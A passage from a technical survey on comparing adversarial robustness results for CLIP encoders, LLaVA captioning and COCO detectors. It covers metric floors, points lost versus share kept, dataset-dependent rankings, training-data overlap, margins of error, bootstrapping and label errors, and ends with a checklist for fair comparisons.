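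*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* calls JPEG compression very effective on ImageNet, but Athalye and colleagues had already cut the accuracy of a defence based on it to 0% by leaving the transformation out of the gradient calculation. An attacker can leave out 8-bit rounding in the same way. An attacker who doesn't know the exact image size or JPEG quality can average the gradient over many likely settings, as attackers do for printed patches.

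To test whether these steps help, a defender therefore has to give the attacker access to them. The evaluator should compute the attack through the whole pipeline, save the altered photograph as a file at its original size, and load that file into the model as a user would.

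## Comparing robustness scores across datasets

Robustness scores from two papers may not be comparable even if both papers use the same ε and image size. For example, a robust accuracy of 55% on ImageNet and an attacked CIDEr of 55 on COCO are in different units. Two accuracies can also differ because of the number of classes, the models' training data or the choice of test images.

### Accuracy, mAP and CIDEr

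The three main scores have different floors and react differently to a single mistake.

| Score | Worthless output | Good output | Cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet images | 0.1% for random guessing | At most 100% | 0.02 points |
| mAP on COCO | About 0 | At most 100 | Depends on the class and the confidence |
| CIDEr on COCO | About 3 for shuffled captions | 85 for people, 155 for the best model in 2023 | Depends on the word and its position |

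Every image counts equally toward an ImageNet score, but on COCO, a missed object lowers mAP more when its class has fewer objects in the test set. Suppose a detector finds every object with no false alarms, and an attack then hides one of them. If the test set has ten objects of that class, the class's AP falls by 10 points and mAP over COCO's 80 classes falls by 0.125 points. If it has 10,000, mAP falls by 0.000125 points.

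Datasets also differ in the accuracy a model can get without using the image. Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP encoders as zero-shot classifiers on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. A zero-shot classifier gets only the names of the classes and picks the one whose text best matches the image. One of the 13, PCAM, has medical images in two classes, and a model that gave the same answer for every image would score about 50% on it, whatever the attack. FARE-4 (the FARE encoder trained at 4/255) scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at 4/255, so it seems to lose nothing, but both scores are about what that model would get.

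An evaluator can subtract the floor before working out how much performance survives:

share kept above the floor = (attacked score − floor) / (clean score − floor)

For LLaVA with FARE-2 on COCO captions at 2/255, this gives (53.6 − 3) / (109.9 − 3), or 47%. For FARE-4 on PCAM, the denominator is zero because the model's clean score equals the floor. The adjustment makes floors comparable, but keeping 47% of a CIDEr score still doesn't mean the same as keeping 47% of an accuracy.

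### Points lost and share kept

Papers summarise the damage from an attack as either the points lost or the share of the clean score that remains. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as in these CIDEr scores for LLaVA at 2/255. The last two columns are calculated from Schlarmann and colleagues' figures.

| Encoder | Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
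| FARE-2 | COCO | 109.9 | 53.6 | 56.3 | 48.8% |
| FARE-2 | Flickr30k | 71.1 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 41.5% |
| FARE-4 | COCO | 102.4 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 55.8% |
| TeCoA-4 | COCO | 88.3 | 50.9 | 37.4 | 57.6% |

With FARE-2, the attack lowers the score by more points on COCO but leaves a larger share of the clean score there. A paper could therefore use the same four numbers to describe the model as either less or more robust on COCO.

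TeCoA-4 loses the fewest points on COCO and keeps the largest share of its clean score, yet its captions under attack score lower than those of either FARE encoder. It has fewer points to lose because its clean score is so low. FARE-4 produces better captions than TeCoA-4 both with and without the attack. A comparison of encoders should therefore use the clean and attacked scores rather than the size of the drop.

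Any error in the clean score also distorts the share kept. The 500 images that Schlarmann and colleagues attacked are probably easier than the full set they used for clean scores. FARE-2 scored 115.9 on those 500 images after a transfer attack. If that were also its clean score on them, the share kept on COCO would fall from 48.8% to 46.2%.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) retested LLaVA with TeCoA and FARE in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, apparently with the same encoders and a budget of 4/255.

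| Encoder | Clean, Schlarmann | Clean, Waseda | Attacked, Schlarmann | Attacked, Waseda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 122.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 106.0 | 40.9 | 42.1 |

The two papers' attacked scores agree to within about a point, but their clean scores differ by up to eight points. In the first paper, TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 both keep about 40% of their clean scores. In the second, FARE-4 still keeps 40%, but TeCoA-4 keeps only 36%. This apparent difference in robustness comes almost entirely from the scores on clean images.

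### Rankings that change with the dataset

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, start from the observation that TeCoA does best on ImageNet and FARE does best elsewhere. Their method, CARE, tries to combine the two. It trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and adds a term to each loss that pulls its output on clean images towards the other's. After every step, it also updates a third encoder, whose weights θ are a running average of the other two:

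θ_CARE ← 0.999 · θ_CARE + 0.001 · (θ_TeCoA + θ_FARE) / 2

Only the third encoder is kept. Training takes 83 hours, compared with about 50 for TeCoA or FARE alone. The table gives accuracy for the classification rows and CIDEr scores for captions generated with LLaVA.

| Test | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 | CARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.2% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.3% | 33.3% | 47.1% |
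| 13 other datasets, clean | 54.2% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| 13 other datasets, 4/255 | 31.9% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| COCO captions, clean | 88.3 | 102.4 | 103.6 |
| COCO captions, 4/255 | 35.3 | 40.9 | 40.5 |

TeCoA-4 beats FARE-4 by 11 points on attacked ImageNet images but loses to it on COCO captions, probably because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels and FARE doesn't.

The clean scores fit this explanation. TeCoA-2 raised CLIP's clean accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet but lowered it from 77.9% to 50.1% on a dataset of car models. FARE-2 scored 74.2% on ImageNet and 70.5% on the car dataset. TeCoA's ImageNet score therefore reflects extra training on the task as well as robustness.

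Some of the 13 "unseen" datasets also overlap with ImageNet. TeCoA-4 beats FARE-4 under attack at 4/255 on five of them. Two of those, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, use ImageNet's own classes, and a third shows breeds of pets, while ImageNet has 120 dog breeds. (The other two are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.)

FARE's advantage outside ImageNet is also less general than it appears in the table. Among the encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA also has the higher average on the 13 other datasets, by 43.6% to 43.1% under attacks at 2/255 and by 27.0% to 20.5% at 4/255. FARE-4's half-point lead under attacks at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, where guessing scores 50%. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4.

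#### A more direct test of the label explanation

TeCoA and FARE use entirely different loss functions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels. Waseda and colleagues came closer to isolating it by keeping FARE's loss and adding a second term that uses text. They tested one version that used the class label and another, called QT-AFT, that used a description of about 50 words that a vision-language model wrote for each ImageNet photograph. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at 4/255, for a smaller CLIP encoder.

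| Training | ImageNet | 16 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| FARE's loss plus class labels | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| FARE's loss plus descriptions (QT-AFT) | 19.6% | 25.8% |

Adding labels raised accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet but by only 0.9 points on average across the other datasets. Adding descriptions left ImageNet accuracy unchanged and raised the average on the other datasets by 3.4 points. All four encoders were trained on the same photographs, so the kind of text determined which datasets showed the robustness.

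Waseda and colleagues also measured how the training attacks change an image's cosine similarity to its class label and to its full description. An attack on TeCoA's loss lowers the similarity to the label from 0.285 to 0.120, but the similarity to the description only from 0.313 to 0.203. An attack on FARE's loss lowers them to 0.170 and 0.157, respectively. TeCoA's training therefore mostly covers attacks on the class name, while an attack on a caption can use everything else in the picture.

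Descriptions didn't help with captioning, however. QT-AFT's encoder was the best for unfamiliar classification datasets, but on attacked COCO images, LLaVA scored 39.2 with it and 42.1 with FARE.

#### Averages that choose the winner

An average over many datasets can hide a reversal. When Waseda and colleagues repeated their test with the larger CLIP encoder on 12 datasets, QT-AFT ranked last under attack.

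| Encoder | PCAM, clean | PCAM, attacked | Average of 12, attacked | Average without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 48.0% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| FARE | 48.0% | 48.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| QT-AFT | 60.7% | 28.4% | 24.7% | 24.3% |

QT-AFT is the only one of the three that beats guessing on clean PCAM images, so it is the only one with correct predictions, beyond lucky guesses, that an attack can change. Removing PCAM from the comparison moves QT-AFT from last place to first.

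The weight given to each dataset in an average can also change which method ranks first. In a comparison on a smaller encoder, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues report an "overall" score that counts ImageNet as much as the 13 other datasets together. On that score, TGA, a method based on TeCoA, leads CARE by 26.0% to 25.5% under attack. If all 14 datasets count equally, CARE leads by 25.5% to 23.7%.

CARE's lead in the earlier table also calls for some caution. The TeCoA and FARE columns match Schlarmann and colleagues' published figures exactly, so Nguyen, Dong and colleagues probably copied them rather than retesting those encoders. They also trained CARE at five times the learning rate that Schlarmann and colleagues used. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on a smaller encoder, FARE's ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from 14.8% to 20.2%, so the learning rate could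 account for part of CARE's lead.

The comparison on the smaller encoder is fairer, because Nguyen, Dong and colleagues retrained every method themselves. In that comparison, CARE scored 25.4% on attacked ImageNet images, below TeCoA's 28.6%, but it scored highest on the other datasets.

### Training on COCO or ImageNet

A model can be tested on a photograph it has never seen but still have trained on thousands of others from the same source, with labels or captions in the same style. The table lists the training data for the main models in these comparisons. The rows for TeCoA, FARE, QT-AFT and DAFT cover only the data used for adversarial fine-tuning.

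| Model or method | From ImageNet | From COCO |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's ImageNet classifiers | Images and labels | Usually nothing |
| COCO detectors | Usually images and labels, for the backbone | Images and boxes |
| TeCoA | Attacked images and labels | Nothing |
| FARE | Attacked images | Nothing |
| QT-AFT | Attacked images and generated descriptions | Nothing directly |
| DAFT | Nothing | Attacked images and human captions |
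| LLaVA-1.5 | Nothing directly | Images, generated descriptions and questions |

The original CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. ImageNet and COCO photographs also come from the web, so CLIP's training data may include some of them. LLaVA's developers generated much of its training text from COCO's captions and bounding boxes, and LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on questions from VQAv2 and OK-VQA. OpenFlamingo was trained mainly on general web data.

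Training on COCO seems to raise clean COCO scores. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, LLaVA scores 45% higher than OpenFlamingo on COCO captions (115.5 vs. 79.7) but only 29% higher on Flickr30k (77.5 vs. 60.1). The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The scores under attack show no similar benefit. LLaVA's COCO score with the ordinary encoder collapses at 2/255, so training on clean COCO images gave it almost no protection. With FARE-4 at the same budget, LLaVA scores 85% higher than OpenFlamingo on COCO (57.1 to 30.9) and 100% higher on Flickr30k (31.4 to 15.7). If training on COCO made its captions harder to attack, the percentage gap should be larger on COCO.

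Training on *attacked* COCO images, however, could directly improve robustness on similar photographs. Wang and colleagues trained both DAFT and FARE on these images, so comparing the two methods can't show how much the images contribute.

Mixing COCO's splits can also put test photographs in the training set. Most of the Karpathy test images are in the 2017 training set, so a model trained on the 2017 split and evaluated on the Karpathy one would be tested mostly on photographs from its own training data.

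### How many test images are enough?

A score on 500 images is an estimate of the score on all similar images. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin is largest at 50% accuracy. The last column applies when two papers test their models on separate random samples.

| Images | Margin for one accuracy | Margin for a difference |
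|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |

The formula doesn't work for a rate of zero. In Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted test, all 150 attacks on LLaVA with FARE-4 failed. An attack with a 2% success rate would fail 150 times in a row in about one test out of 20, so the result doesn't rule out that rate.

When a sample is small, even a large gain can fall within the margin of error. When Waseda and colleagues removed the nouns from their training descriptions, accuracy under attack on DTD, a texture dataset, rose from 14.6% to 20.8%. They suggest that adjectives matter more for textures. They report using 1,000 images per dataset, but all 12 DTD scores in this experiment are multiples of 1/96 after rounding. If the sample was 96 images, the number classified correctly rose from 14 to 20, and the margin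 of error on each score is at least ±7 points.

Other differences are too large to be explained by sampling. Waseda and colleagues report a clean ImageNet accuracy of 69.3% for the larger TeCoA encoder with public weights, while Schlarmann and colleagues report 75.2%. With 1,000 images, the margin of sampling error would be less than ±3 points. The wording of the class texts may explain the gap, since Schlarmann and colleagues average over several phrasings for each class and Waseda and colleagues mention only "a photo of" followed by the class name.

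#### Paired comparisons

Testing both models on the same images gives a much smaller margin, because an image that both models get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. If b is the number of images that only model A gets right and c is the number that only model B gets right, then

difference = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose that models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 images, and that 60 are classified correctly only by A and 30 only by B. A leads by 3.0 points with a margin of ±1.9, so its lead is probably real. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the margin could be as large as ±4.4, and the same lead could be due to chance.

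Calculating the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores requires each model's result on each image, which papers rarely publish. RobustBench's top two ImageNet models differ by six correct images out of 5,000, or 0.12 percentage points. If there are 400 images that only one of the two models classifies correctly, 203 for the leader and 197 for the other, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

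#### Bootstrapping CIDEr and mAP

The formulas for accuracy don't apply to CIDEr or mAP, but an evaluator can estimate their margins by bootstrapping:

1. Draw n images at random from the n test images, with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' scores on this new sample, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
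4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For CIDEr, the evaluator can calculate each caption's score once and then resample the scores. The phrase weights should stay fixed, because a photograph that appears three times in a sample would otherwise make its own phrases look common.

Testing both models on the same images reduces the margin of error here too. Suppose, using invented figures, that individual captions' CIDEr scores have a standard deviation of 60 and that the difference between two models on the same image has a standard deviation of 30. With 500 images, the margin for the difference between the models is ±7.4 on separate samples and ±2.6 on shared ones. FARE-4's 5.6-point lead over TeCoA-4 on COCO at 4/255 would then exceed the margin only if both models captioned the same images. The 0.4-point difference between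 FARE-4 and CARE-4 would be within the margin in both cases.

mAP takes more computation because it ranks the boxes from all images together, so the evaluator has to rebuild the ranking for every new sample. The evaluator should draw whole images and keep all their boxes together. An attack that works on a photograph often affects several of its objects at once, and drawing boxes separately would treat those failures as independent and make the margin too small. Rare classes can also drop out of a sample, and COCO's code then leaves them out of the mean.

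These margins don't account for the choice of datasets. TeCoA-4's average over 13 datasets, with 1,000 images each, has a sampling margin of about ±0.7 points, but including or excluding PCAM changes the average by a full point. The margins also don't account for how much the score would change if the developers retrained the model from a different random seed.

### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNet's organisers found in a manual check that 0.3% of labels were wrong. At that rate, about 17 of RobustBench's 5,000 images would have a wrong label, nearly three times the number of images that separates its top two models.

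A wrong label usually lowers every model's score about equally. A model that correctly names the object is marked wrong before the attack starts, so the image adds nothing to its robust accuracy. Wrong labels therefore lower the highest achievable score, but they affect the ranking only if one model has learned the annotators' mistakes and another hasn't.

Photographs with a second valid label, such as one of a desk with a lamp on it, are a larger problem. They could also favour TeCoA over FARE on ImageNet, because TeCoA is trained on the labels and can learn which of two objects the dataset tends to name, while FARE is trained without them. Testing both encoders on images that contain a single object would show whether this affects the comparison.

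Missing boxes in COCO can cause an attack to raise a detector's score. Suppose a photograph has two bottles and the annotators labelled only one. The detector finds the unlabelled bottle at a confidence of 0.9 and the labelled one at 0.8. The first detection counts as a false positive, so AP for bottles is 0.5. An attack that hides the unlabelled bottle raises AP to 1.

For captions, annotators' disagreement matters more than their errors, since a model can lose points by switching to another correct caption.

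### A checklist for comparing two results

Few published results meet all the conditions for a fair comparison. Winter and colleagues list the datasets and scores used for 12 recent attacks on detectors. No dataset appears in all 12 tests, and success rate is the only score listed for five of the attacks. The OSFD tests used only 2,000 images from VOC 2012. CAA, EBAD and one other mislabelling attack share two datasets, a norm and a type of score, but CAA and EBAD apply ε differently.

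Before crediting a difference in robustness to the models, a reader should check that both results have the following in common:

- **Images.** Both models faced the same photographs, and each model's clean and attacked scores come from the same set.
- **Correct answers.** The labels, boxes or reference captions are the same. For zero-shot classifiers, so are the class names and the wording around them.
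- **Score.** The papers use the same metric, IoU threshold, class weights and software, and count mistakes made before the attack in the same way.
- **Attacker.** The goal, norm, budget and access to the model match, and the attacker alters the image at the same size and stage of processing.
- **Attack strength.** The evaluators attacked both models equally hard, since a weak attack can add more than 20 CIDEr points to FARE's score. A white-box attack must use the exact copy under test, because TOG's attacks on one implementation of YOLOv3 did far less damage to another.
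- **Training data.** Neither model trained on the test photographs, and both had similar access to the dataset's images, labels and captions, including attacked versions.
- **Margin of error.** The difference is larger than the margin from a paired test or a bootstrap.

If only the training data differs, the comparison can still show which finished model is more robust on that dataset, but not that its architecture or training method is better.
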